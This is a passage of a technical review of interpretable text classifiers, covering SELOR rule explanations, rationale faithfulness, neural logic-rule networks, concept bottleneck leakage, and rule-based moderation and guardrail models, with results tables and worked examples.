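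### Accuracy, and training on wrong labels

Lee and colleagues tested SELOR on Yelp reviews, labeled positive or negative, and on a smaller dataset with 18,330 training articles, labeled news or clickbait. They compared it with RCN and with SENN, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018. SENN predicts from a weighted sum, as logistic regression does, but a network computes new weights for each text. An extra term in its loss penalizes abrupt changes in the weights between similar texts. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs.

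| Classifier | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, RoBERTa | Clickbait, BERT | Clickbait, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without explanations | 97.39 | 97.90 | 62.27 | 63.72 |
| SENN | 96.00 | 96.97 | 55.64 | 57.93 |
| RCN | 97.31 | 98.03 | 59.91 | 59.37 |
| SELOR | 97.28 | 97.78 | 60.31 | 64.14 |

SELOR comes close to the unexplained network in all four columns. The largest gap, two points on Clickbait with BERT, is about one and a half standard errors, so these runs don't establish that the rules reduce accuracy. RCN does equally well on Yelp but falls behind on Clickbait with RoBERTa. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RCN's fixed list of rules.

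They also flipped the labels of 5% to 20% of the training examples at random. SELOR did better than the other self-explaining models at every level of noise, and above 10% noise it beat the unexplained networks by 2.4% to 13.7%. A rule's confidence depends on many examples, so random errors are unlikely to change its prediction. If 95% of the texts that match a rule are positive, flipping a fifth of all labels lowers the share to 77%, and the rule still predicts "positive". An ordinary network, by contrast, can memorise individual wrong labels. Rules would not have the same protection against systematic errors, such as labellers consistently misreading sarcasm, because these would not average out.

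### What readers thought of the reasons

Nine native English speakers each judged the reasons that five methods produced for 50 Yelp predictions. They marked a reason as good if it naturally led to the prediction, even if it contained some irrelevant words. They also chose the best reason for each review.

| Method | Judged good | Judged best |
|---|---|---|
| SELOR | 94.4% | 46.7% |
| LIME | 89.8% | 34.2% |
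| Anchor | 84.4% | 18.0% |
| RCN | 64.0% | 2.0% |
| SENN | 34.4% | 2.4% |

For a parent's review describing a dentist as patient, SELOR's explanation was the words "amazing", "relaxing", "comfortable" and "enjoyable". Anchor's was "amazing" and "so", and SENN's was only "about". RCN's combined the presence of "amazing" with the absence of "went", "seeing" and "did". One participant rejected nearly all of RCN's reasons, apparently because people seldom judge a review by words it doesn't contain.

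SELOR's lead over LIME is fairly small, and the set-up may partly explain it. SELOR could not pick very common words, which made its explanations less likely to look silly. LIME and Anchor also explained a different classifier, the unexplained network. If that network did respond to "so", Anchor's explanation was accurate and readers still marked it down. The study measured human precision and did not measure faithfulness. Lee and colleagues suggest that the unexplained network may rely on more irrelevant words.

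Participants saw every explanation as a plain list of words, without LIME's weights or SELOR's confidence, so they were not judging the explanations as rules. In a smaller study that came closer to testing that, three participants saw 1,000 of SELOR's rules without the reviews and guessed the label. When their guesses were treated as the correct labels, SELOR's predictions had an F1 of 90% for rules in the highest of five confidence bands and 53% for those in the lowest. People can therefore predict the label quite well from a high-confidence rule, and low confidence is a usable warning that they may not be able to.

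### Removing "vegas"

To look for weaknesses, Lee and colleagues grouped the rules for 20,000 reviews into ten clusters and examined the five with the lowest training accuracy. The least accurate cluster, at 83.9%, contained 62 reviews that were not in English, so their rules were full of words such as "nicht" and "eine". Another contained short reviews in which the network had found few useful words. In a third, the word "vegas" repeatedly appeared as a reason to label a review positive.

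Lee and colleagues removed "vegas" from the list of candidate atoms and classified the 169 affected reviews again, without retraining. Some of the new rules used more sensible words, such as "worth" or "tasteless". Others used "las" or had one atom fewer. SELOR now misclassified at least one review, which had no obvious sentiment and for which "vegas" may have been the most useful clue. They concluded that it might be better to discourage the word than to ban it.

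Such an edit takes effect immediately, but it changes only which words a rule may contain. BERT still receives the whole review, including "vegas", and the network could use that word to predict "positive" and then select "worth" for the rule. Someone who needed a classifier to ignore a word, such as a nationality, would also have to delete it from the input.

### How the choice of a reason can carry the decision

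Researchers have studied this problem mostly in select-then-predict models, where a selector network picks words from the text and a predictor network assigns the label from those words alone. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. A selector might have learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. If it also learned from reasons written by people, who would avoid citing "Iran", it could pass "disappointed" to the predictor instead. The predictor then labels the review negative, and the reader believes that "disappointed" was the cause, although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the label. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. It predicts the label itself before selecting words,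 and the predictor then makes a second prediction from those words.

They also describe a cruder failure, in which the selection itself encodes the label. A selector could pick words from the beginning of a text for one class and from the end for another, and the predictor could learn to use the positions and ignore the words. To check whether the positions carry such information, they trained a classifier on the positions of the selected words alone. For one film-review model, this classifier predicted the model's label correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictor could therefore have used the positions, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

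Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how easily a predictor learns meaningless patterns. They trained a predictor on fragments of beer reviews, using a selector that chose a random 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training data. During ordinary training, however, a selector gets its feedback from such a predictor and may learn to keep selecting whatever pattern the predictor has learned. In one of their examples, the selector chose only a full stop as the reason for a positive label.

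SELOR is well protected against codes. Lee and colleagues trained its confidence network on rules sampled without the selector, then froze it. If a word is equally common in positive and negative reviews, a rule based on it gets a confidence near 0.5 however the selector uses the word. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that training a selector and predictor together lets predictions leak into the explanations. As a similar safeguard for explanation methods in general, they propose a predictor that learns the true relation between labels and any subset of the input.

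This safeguard does not prevent a dominant selector from picking genuine evidence for a decision it has already made. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) constructs such a case. An opaque classifier reads the whole sentence and decides on a sentiment. A selector then picks the three most positive words if the decision was "positive", or the three most negative otherwise, and a final classifier labels the sentence from those three words. The result looks reasonable, but the system is as opaque as its first classifier. SELOR's loss encourages almost the same behaviour.

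A simple case shows how far this can go. Suppose that every review contains one word with 0.95 confidence in "positive" and another with 0.95 confidence in "negative", and let q be the probability that the network picks the positive word. SELOR's formula becomes

> p(positive|x) = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q

The prediction now depends only on q, which the network computes from the full text in a way that nobody can read. The model still satisfies the constraint that the label may depend only on the rule, yet it is an ordinary neural classifier with its output slightly rescaled. Real reviews are less balanced. If a review contains no word that indicates "positive", the network can't find a confident positive rule, so the constraint does limit what it can predict.

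Some of Lee and colleagues' results suggest that SELOR's accuracy comes mostly from which words it picks. Joining the atoms with OR instead of AND only changed the F1 on Yelp with BERT from 96.26 to 96.21, even though "lousy OR bad" matches many more reviews than "lousy AND bad". A random forest, which uses only readable rules, scored 73.03, compared with 97.13 for SELOR with RoBERTa. Lee and colleagues present this as a weakness of fully transparent models. It also indicates how much SELOR's accuracy depends on the network that picks the words, although a random forest is a weak baseline and they did not try logistic regression on the same words. Okajima and Sadamasa acknowledge a similar dependence in RCN, which they expect to be more accurate than pure rules because the network that selects the rules can use features that people can't interpret.

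A reader of a SELOR rule can be sure that the words occur in the text and, if the confidence estimate is right, that most training texts with those words have the predicted label. The reader can't tell whether the same text contains an equally strong rule for the opposite label. An operator could check by searching the text for the most confident opposing rule and showing both. If a review contained "amazing" and nothing that supported the opposite label, the displayed rule would be a nearly complete justification. If the review was mixed, the reader would at least know that the network had selected between competing rules.

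Jacovi and Goldberg propose openly reversing the order. A predictor labels the full text, and a selector then finds words to which the same predictor gives the same label. The words are treated as evidence for the decision, without any suggestion that they caused it. This does not reduce accuracy, but unlike SELOR, it does not guarantee that the label comes from the reason.

### Stability and coverage

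A network's opacity would matter less if its choice of reasons were predictable. Zheng and colleagues tested this on two select-then-predict models by replacing one word in a film-review sentence with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". The selection changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other, even when the label stayed the same. In the first model, which was also the more accurate, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give.

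Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SELOR doesn't guarantee similar rules for similar texts, but argue that its rules should be fairly stable because the network searches for the rule with the highest confidence, and two rules rarely tie. When they trained SELOR on Yelp with five random seeds, the models shared 90.04% of their atoms on average, and 71.27% of the rules were identical. This is quite consistent given how many combinations of atoms are possible, but a retrained model would still give a different reason for more than a quarter of reviews, which might not match the explanation a company had already given a customer.

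The evidence on small changes to a text is more limited, consisting of four reviews that Lee and colleagues edited by hand. Replacing "pizza" and "waiters" with "pasta" and "servers" did not change the rule "awful AND cold AND rude", while replacing "cold" and "rude" with "undercooked" and "unfriendly" brought the new words into the rule. Both results are sensible, but four examples cannot replace the systematic test that Zheng and colleagues ran.

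Low coverage is harder to deal with. The rule "awesome AND tasty" covers 0.37% of the 56,000 training reviews, or about 200. Covering every review would take about 270 rules of this size even if none overlapped, and SELOR's four-word rules usually match fewer reviews. Someone who wants to approve a classifier before using it therefore has too many rules to read. Grouping the rules into clusters gives a rough overview, as it did with the non-English reviews. First-order rules could help, and Lee and colleagues also suggest learned concepts such as "strong positive phrase". RCN already lets the user set a maximum number of distinct rules, though its rules made much less sense to readers.

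SELOR has attracted some attention since 2022, but there seem to be no independent tests of its accuracy or its explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups it with RCN under the name "rule generation networks" and describes how both work. Some newer work returns to a single set of rules for all texts. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), the classifier has a written rulebook for each task and uses a default label when no rule applies. For peer reviews of research papers, one rule predicts rejection if the reviewers mention limited novelty or missing comparisons, with an exception for faults that the researchers could fix. A person can read and dispute that rule before the classifier is applied to any paper. But the rule's condition is much vaguer than "the text contains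 *awful*", and applying it still requires judging whether a fault is fixable.

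## Networks that learn logical formulas over words and concepts

SELOR produces too many rules for anyone to read before the classifier is used. A network can instead learn one formula per class and apply it to every text. Usually, units in one layer learn ANDs, and a unit in the next layer learns which of them to join with OR. After training, the weights must still be converted into a discrete rule, which can reduce accuracy. For text, it also matters whether the formula's atoms are single words or broader concepts such as "rude service".

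### An AND layer and an OR layer

DR-Net, which Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021) propose in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, is about the simplest network of this kind. Each input x is 1 if an atom is true and 0 if it is false. An AND unit with weights w computes

> y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and outputs "true" only if y is exactly 1. This happens when every atom with a positive weight is true and every atom with a negative weight is false. Atoms with a weight of zero have no effect.

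Suppose one unit has a weight of 2 for "refund", −1.5 for "thanks" and 0 for all other words. A text with "refund" but not "thanks" gives y = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so the unit is true. If the text also contains "thanks", y drops to −0.5, and if it contains neither word, y is −1. The unit computes "refund" AND NOT "thanks". Another unit, with weights of 1 for "broken" and 0.5 for "again", computes "broken" AND "again". The OR unit either selects or ignores each AND unit, and is true if at least one selected unit is true. If it selects both, the network computes the complaint rule used earlier to illustrate DNF.

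Only the signs of DR-Net's weights matter, so the printed rule is exactly what the network computes. Like SELOR, DR-Net needs a substitute gradient for training because its outputs are all-or-nothing. The loss also penalises the number of rules and atoms, which pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero. Without this penalty, every rule could end up including every word.

The OR in the last layer makes the rules easier to read. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, trained two networks to tell from finished tic-tac-toe boards whether × had won. Their own network, built only from ANDs and ORs, recovered the rules of the game exactly. An earlier network, with similar logical units but a weighted sum as its last layer, spread the rules over many units that made little sense individually.

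### From continuous weights to crisp rules

Neural DNF models, another family of two-layer networks, keep soft values while they classify. Atoms are 1 when true and −1 when false, and an AND unit computes

> output = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + max|w| − Σ|w|)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and a positive output counts as true. An OR unit uses the same formula with the signs of the last two terms reversed.

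Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give the example of an AND unit with weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. To make it concrete, let these be the weights for "awful", "slow", "cold", "tasty" and "rude" in a unit that detects positive restaurant reviews. The constant part is 6 − 18 = −12. A review that contains "tasty" and none of the other words gives 18 − 12 = 6 before tanh. Each atom that goes against its weight lowers this by twice the size of the weight. One mismatch on a small weight leaves 2, so the unit is still true, but two leave −2, and a single mismatch on "awful" or "rude" leaves −6. The unit is therefore equivalent to this DNF rule:

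> IF (NOT "awful" AND NOT "rude" AND NOT "slow" AND NOT "cold") OR (NOT "awful" AND NOT "rude" AND NOT "slow" AND "tasty") OR (NOT "awful" AND NOT "rude" AND NOT "cold" AND "tasty"), THEN positive.

Thresholding, the older way of translating such a unit, sets small weights to zero and treats the rest as equal, which gives a single AND. No threshold works well here. Keeping all five words gives a rule that differs from the unit on 3 of the 32 possible word combinations. For example, it rejects a review that calls the food tasty and the service slow, although the unit accepts it. Dropping the three small weights gives "NOT awful AND NOT rude", which differs on 4 combinations.

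Baugh and colleagues instead split the unit into several crisp ANDs. Each AND can leave out any set of atoms whose weights total less than half the largest weight. In the example, this limit is 3, so an AND can leave out one small atom but not two, which produces exactly the three combinations above.

On ten datasets, thresholding lowered F1 by 0.03 to 0.32, and splitting lowered it by 0.003 to 0.043. Splitting did better on nine of the ten. The largest difference was on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, where the drop was 0.316 with thresholding and 0.029 with splitting. Splitting still lowers F1 because the OR layer can respond to how strongly an AND unit is true, which a crisp rule can't express. The rules were also compact. For predicting diabetes from health data, the model needed about 28 rules with two atoms each on average, while a decision tree with a slightly higher F1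 had over 31,000 branches.

Six of the ten datasets are tables of attributes, and four describe how genes switch each other on and off. None contains text. Perreault and colleagues also tested their network on tables and gene networks. The time needed to split a unit grows exponentially with the number of inputs it uses. A table may have a few dozen columns, but a text classifier can have thousands of words as inputs, so applying the method to text would require discarding most words first.

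### Logic Explained Networks and their text version

Logic Explained Networks (LENs) discard most of their inputs during training. *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) applies them to text and introduces LENp, a version with an improved way of producing rules.

A LEN is an ordinary multilayer network with a pruning mechanism at the input. In the text version, each input is a score for one word, which is high if the word is frequent in the text but rare in other texts. For each class, the network adds up the sizes of the weights from each word to the first layer, then converts these sums into importance scores with a rescaled softmax. Training penalises the entropy of the importance scores, which is high when importance is spread evenly, so a few words end up with most of the importance. Words with an importance score of at least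 0.5 count as relevant.

The explanation of a single prediction joins the relevant words with AND, putting NOT before any that the text lacks. For a whole class, the LEN joins the most frequent of these local rules with OR, adding a rule only if it improves accuracy on held-out data. The result is again in DNF. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) calls the formulas first-order, but as in Geng and colleagues' rules, "for all" ranges only over whole inputs.

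The importance score doesn't indicate whether a word counts for or against the class. One programming question in the data is about a .NET collection but doesn't mention the language C#, and the model correctly tags it as C#. Both ".NET" and "C#" are important words for this tag, so the original LEN gives the rule ".NET" AND NOT "C#", as if the absence of "C#" were a reason for the tag. LENp checks each atom by flipping it. Adding "C#" to the question raises the probability of the tag, so LENp drops NOT "C#" and keeps only ".NET". LENp also tries every combination of the most frequent local rules when it builds the class-wide formula, instead of adding them one at a time. Ten local rules give 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but the number doubles with each further rule.

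Jain and colleagues used StackSample, which contains a tenth of the questions and answers on the programming site Stack Overflow. The task is to assign tags to questions, and they compared explanations for the C#, Java and Python tags. Each method explained the same random forest.

| Method | Faithfulness score | Sensitivity | Planted words found, weaker bias | Planted words found, stronger bias |
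|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENp | 0.049 | 0 | 80% | 95% |
| Original LEN | 0.499 | 0 | 10% | 55% |
| LIME, discretised inputs | 0.441 | 1.403 | 5% | 25% |
| LIME, continuous inputs | 0.392 | 1.398 | 0% | 0% |

The faithfulness score is the forest's average prediction as the inputs are changed one after another, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. A low average means that the top-ranked words mattered most. The original LEN did slightly worse than LIME, so LENp's lead must come from the flipping test. However, this test and the faithfulness score both measure how changing words affects the prediction, which gives LENp a built-in advantage.

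Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes after a tiny change to the input, here at most 0.02 in any word's score. The LEN is trained once and reports whole words, so such changes don't change its rules, whereas LIME fits a new weighted sum for every text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes would also alter the LEN's explanations. They didn't try replacing words with synonyms, the test that Zheng and colleagues used on select-then-predict models.

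The most practical result comes from a test with planted words. Jain and colleagues added meaningless words to 30% or 35% of the C# training texts but only 5% of the others, then checked whether the class-wide explanation revealed that the model used them. LENp's explanations usually revealed this.

They also surveyed 26 students and researchers, 23 of whom had experience in machine learning or computer science. The respondents found the local explanations from LIME and LENp about equally easy to understand. The class-wide explanations differed more. In one task, a classifier had wrongly learned to associate "add" with C#, and respondents had to name the word it should ignore. Twenty-two succeeded with LENp's formula and 16 with LIME's explanation. In another task, they had to choose which of two classifiers would do better on new texts. Nineteen chose correctly with LENp and 13 with LIME,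 the number expected from guessing. Each difference is only six people, but the results agree with the planted-word experiment.

As a classifier, the LEN did slightly worse than a nearly identical network without the pruning. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat both. Jain and colleagues did not test a transformer, and their inputs lose the order of the words, so "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful" gives the model the same input as that sentence with its clauses swapped. Even when the LEN is the classifier, the network's layers compute the label and the formula only approximates them. An operator could classify with the formula alone, but Jain and colleagues don't report how accurate it is or how often it agrees with the network.

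### From words to named concepts

A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in a text, such as rude service. A rule over concepts needs only one atom for rude service, whereas a rule over words would need a long list of phrases like "The waiter ignored us for half an hour", which describes it without the word "rude". For hate speech, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of concepts ranging from topics, such as "personal threats", to features of language, such as "irony or sarcasm".

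Concept bottleneck models, which researchers first developed for images, classify in two steps. A network predicts a score for each concept, and a label predictor then uses only these scores. For a restaurant review, a reader can see that the model scored the service as rude and the food as good, and can correct a wrong score to see whether the label changes. The network that predicts the scores is still opaque, like the semantic parser that RuleNN's rules rely on.

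Training the concept scores normally requires labels for each concept. The best-known text dataset with such labels is CEBaB, which *MCCE* (2024) describes. Annotators edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to produce 15,089 texts, for example by changing praise for the food into criticism. Each text has a rating of one to five stars and a label of positive, negative or unknown for each of food, service, noise and ambiance. To avoid the cost of human labels, some later systems ask a language model to propose or label concepts.

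### CLMN and its fuzzy rules

The Concept Language Model Network (CLMN; Yang, 2025) combines concepts with soft logic. It starts from a language model such as BERT and predicts concepts for each restaurant review. The training data combines CEBaB with Yelp reviews that ChatGPT labelled, and adds concepts that ChatGPT proposed, such as cleanliness.

For each concept, CLMN computes one embedding for the case that the concept is active and another for the case that it is inactive. It mixes them in proportion to the concept's probability. Two small networks then read the mixed embedding and give the concept a polarity P and a relevance R for each class, both between 0 and 1. According to Yang, a high polarity means that the concept is positively related to the class, and a high relevance means that it provides strong support in this text. The rule for a class is

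> score = minimum over all concepts of max(1 − P, R)

This is the Gödel version of "for every concept, NOT P OR R", which means that any concept positively related to the class must also support it. If food has P = 0.9 and R = 0.8, its value is 0.8. If noise has P = 0.7 and R = 0.3, its value is 0.3, and the class score is also 0.3.

Yang wants the rules to capture how concepts modify one another, as "not" modifies "severe" in a medical text. The formula does this only in a limited way, because each small network processes one concept at a time and the formula combines the concepts only by taking the minimum of their values. A concept with a polarity of 0 should count against the class, but the formula gives it a value of 1, so it can never lower the score. A concept's truth value affects the score only through the embedding and doesn't appear in the rule, so a reader can't work out the result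 from "noise: negative" and the printed rule.

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Rules alone" means the label that the fuzzy rules would give.

| Language model | Without CLMN | CLMN, final label | CLMN, rules alone | CLMN, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.49 | 69.26 | 65.35 | 85.85 |
| RoBERTa | 71.21 | 71.56 | 64.68 | 87.52 |
| GPT-2 | 63.39 | 63.60 | 62.72 | 87.12 |
| LSTM | 47.54 | 47.19 | 38.08 | 75.65 |

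CLMN's final label is about as accurate as the plain language model's, and Yang concludes that interpretability barely reduces accuracy. But a separate layer computes this label from the concept embeddings and the language model's original features of the whole text, without using the rules. The rules make their own prediction, which has its own term in the training loss. When Yang switched that term off for BERT, the rules' accuracy fell to 19.59%, while the final label's accuracy stayed at 69.57%.

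The rules therefore describe a decision made elsewhere in the model, and their fidelity, or how often they match the final label, is unknown. As with FA-RNN's recovered expressions, accuracy figures only set limits on fidelity, which for BERT are about 35% and 96%. Yang treats the 3.91-point gap in accuracy between BERT's final label and the rules as the share of labels that the concepts can't fully explain, but the rules could differ from the final label more often than that. An operator could let the rules decide instead, which would lower accuracy by about four points with BERT and seven with RoBERTa.

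In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose a way to measure how much a model depends on a sidechannel, their term for an extra input such as CLMN's text features. They replace the sidechannel with a value that doesn't depend on the input and count how many predictions stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly on this measure, sometimes even when the concepts contained everything needed for the task. Penalizing reliance on the sidechannel improved the scores greatly. In a model that judged whether a face was young, the penalty shifted the largest weights from unnamed features to concepts such as grey hair, and reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. These experiments used images, but the same test would work for CLMN.

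### Concept leakage

Removing the sidechannel does not guarantee that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Suppose two reviews complain about noise, and the network scores "noisy" at 0.95 if the food was also bad and 0.85 if it was good. A reader sees a noisy restaurant in both cases, but the difference in scores gives the label predictor information about the food. This is concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept. SELOR's choice of rule can hide a decision in a similar way.

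*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the task if its predicted score has more mutual information with the label than its true value has. It leaks information about another concept if the two predicted scores have more mutual information with each other than the two true values have. In one experiment, the label was true if either of two concepts was true. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, the scores for one concept came to resemble the label more than the concept.

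A concept score can be accurate and still leak, meaning that it carries information about something other than its concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for the concept "young". To detect leakage, the paper suggests predicting the label from the concepts least related to it, first using their true values and then their predicted scores. If the predicted scores work better, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

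CLMN's paired embeddings make leakage likely, because a list of numbers can hold far more information than a yes or no. They follow the design of concept embedding models, which Parisini and colleagues found to leak both kinds of information. Yang's own results also suggest leakage. With BERT and no training on concept labels, concept accuracy was only 26.46%, so the concept names meant very little. Yet the rules reached 67.32% at predicting ratings, two points more than with properly trained concepts. CLMN's rules can therefore predict ratings well without meaningful concepts, although this result doesn't measure how much the normal version leaks.

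Leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports them for four types of concept model, from a single training run each. Concept embedding models leaked almost twice as much information about the label as a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 compared with 0.052. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so low leakage doesn't show that the concepts decide the label.

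The surest way to prevent leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and to train the concept network and the label predictor separately. Rounding removes the decimals that could carry extra information, and separate training means the concept network gets no feedback from the labels. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. However, these models lose accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, if a rating depends partly on price and no concept covers price, a strict bottleneck can't take price into account.

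Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that incomplete concept lists are normal, and that a useful model then needs some leakage. On this view, the test of a model is whether its label improves when a person corrects the concepts. Training can encourage this directly by also minimising the error when all concepts have their correct values. Judging a model by its response to corrections is reasonable for someone who works with the model and corrects it, but less helpful to someone who only receives an explanation, because the stated concepts may still be a small part of the reason for the label. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections while much of the relevant information still bypasses the concepts.

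Another approach makes the list of concepts more complete. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a large pool of machine-discovered concepts and repeatedly adds the one that best explains where the bottleneck still disagrees with an unrestricted model. It uses few concepts for easy inputs and more for hard ones. On six image and two text datasets, its accuracy stayed close to the unrestricted model's, and it used fewer concepts than comparable methods.

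Concepts that a machine discovers also need names. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, train concepts inside a text classifier without concept labels, then name them with help from a language model. They warn that such a name can sound plausible even when there is little evidence for it. To check that the classifier uses its concepts, they switch off those that most support a prediction and compare the effect with switching off the same number at random. Switching off the chosen concepts had a much larger effect in the emotion and toxicity tests. This shows that the classifier relies on those concepts, but not that their names fit. For example, a concept called "noisy" could pass the test even if it also carried information about the food. The classifier's accuracy stayed close to that of an unrestricted one on toxic comments but fell on fine-grained emotions,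 especially for rare labels.

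## Applying written rules in content moderation

Content moderation usually starts with a written policy on what users may not post. Users whose posts are removed often want to know which rule they broke, and moderators revise the policy as new slang and new kinds of fraud appear. A classifier is therefore more useful if a moderator can cite a rule for each decision, edit that rule, and verify that the classifier applied it.

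Many platforms still rely on block lists, key phrases and regular expressions because these are easy to understand and change. *Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that flags a text if it contains "hate" or "loathe" together with "women". The rule misses "Women should not be allowed to vote" and wrongly flags "I hate how badly this company pays women". Neural classifiers handle such sentences better, but an ordinary one doesn't link its decisions to any policy.

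### Comparing a message with examples of a rule

Rule By Example (RBE) gives each rule at least one exemplar, a text that the rule correctly identifies as hateful. It uses two networks, each about the size of BERT, to turn texts into embeddings. The text encoder reads the message. A program finds the rules whose conditions hold for the message, and the rule encoder reads the exemplars of those rules, joined into one text, but not the conditions. If no condition holds, the rule encoder reads exemplars drawn at random from the whole list.

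Training adjusts both encoders according to the distance D between the two embeddings, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The loss is

> ½D² for a hateful message, and ½ max(m − D, 0)² for any other

where m is a margin. Take a margin of 0.5 and a distance of 0.3. If the message is hateful, the loss is 0.045, and training moves the embeddings closer together. If the message is harmless and matched a rule by accident, the loss is 0.02, and training pushes the embeddings apart until the distance reaches 0.5. Researchers call this contrastive learning.

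The rule's condition selects exemplars, and the trained system labels a message hateful if its embedding is close enough to theirs. RBE can therefore clear a message that matches a rule and flag one that matches none, which is how it corrects rules that are too broad or too narrow. When no rule matches, however, the label may depend partly on which exemplars the program happened to draw.

To explain a flagged message, RBE runs two searches after the prediction. The first lists the rules whose conditions hold for the message. The second finds the exemplars whose embeddings are most similar to the message's, and the rules they belong to. A moderator can cite a rule from the first search and point to the matching words, but a rule from the second may not apply to the message, and citing it would be hard to explain to the person who wrote the message.

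Some of the rules and exemplars are also poor. One comment is flagged under a rule that matches text containing "so" and "gay", which would also match "I'm so happy for my gay brother". Another rule matches a common insult, and its exemplar is a remark about tuna that contains the same word. Clarke and colleagues chose the exemplars at random from the training texts that each rule labelled correctly.

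They tested RBE on three datasets. HateXplain has about 20,000 texts, over half of them hateful or offensive. Jigsaw has about 230,000 Wikipedia comments, and only about 1% of its test comments attack someone's identity. The Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD) has about 25,000 Reddit entries, and about 10% of its test entries attack someone's identity. The table shows F1 scores with a general list of 2,957 hateful words and phrases. MPNet is a network similar to BERT. They used a version that others had already trained to compare sentences.

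| Dataset | Rules alone | BERT | RBE with BERT | MPNet | RBE with MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.719 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| Jigsaw | 0.226 | 0.563 | 0.602 | 0.581 | 0.604 |
| CAD | 0.290 | 0.433 | 0.445 | 0.463 | 0.476 |

RBE does far better than the bare rules. On Jigsaw, five out of six comments that the rules flag are not hateful, compared with about half of those flagged by RBE with MPNet. RBE's advantage over an ordinary classifier is much smaller, ranging from zero to 3.9 points when both use the same underlying network. Clarke and colleagues report gains of up to 4.3 points, a figure that comes from comparing RBE using MPNet with plain BERT. They used several random seeds but don't report the spread, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

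RBE is also meant to be easy to edit. According to Clarke and colleagues, a moderator can cover a new slang term without retraining by adding a rule and one exemplar. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Deleting a rule might have little effect, because a message can still be close to the exemplars of other rules. A moderator can check that a cited rule matches the message, but can't check whether the rule was the reason for the label.

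### Category scores and weighted rules

A guardrail is a classifier that checks what people send to a language model and what the model replies. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses written rules to help calculate its result. Existing moderation models first score a message for categories such as "self-harm" and "sexual", and for "unsafe" overall. Direct rules connect a category to the overall verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". Indirect rules connect categories to each other, as in "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". Kang and Li call these rules first-order, but the rules refer only to whole texts, as Geng and colleagues' rules do.

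The scores and rules meet in a Markov logic network, a model in which each rule has a weight and breaking a rule makes a situation less likely instead of impossible. The network considers every way of making the categories and the verdict true or false. Each of these combinations is called a possible world, and its value is

> (product of the probabilities of its parts) × e^(sum of the weights of the rules that hold in it)

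Suppose the scoring models give a message 0.8 for self-harm and 0.3 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe" with a weight of 2. Since e² is about 7.39, the four possible worlds have these values:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | From the scores | Does the rule hold? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | yes | 1.77 |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | no | 0.56 |
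| false | true | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | yes | 0.44 |
| false | false | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | yes | 1.03 |

The two worlds in which the message is unsafe add up to 2.21 out of a total of 3.80. The rule therefore raises the probability that the message is unsafe from 0.30 to 0.58, enough to flag it at a threshold of 0.5.

A single direct rule with weight w multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 1/(1 − s + s × e^−w), where s is the category's score. Here the factor is about 3.2. Even a very large weight would raise the factor only to 5 and the probability of "unsafe" to 0.68, because the self-harm score is only 0.80. Like the soft "if-then", the rule also works in reverse, lowering the probability of self-harm from 0.80 to 0.61.

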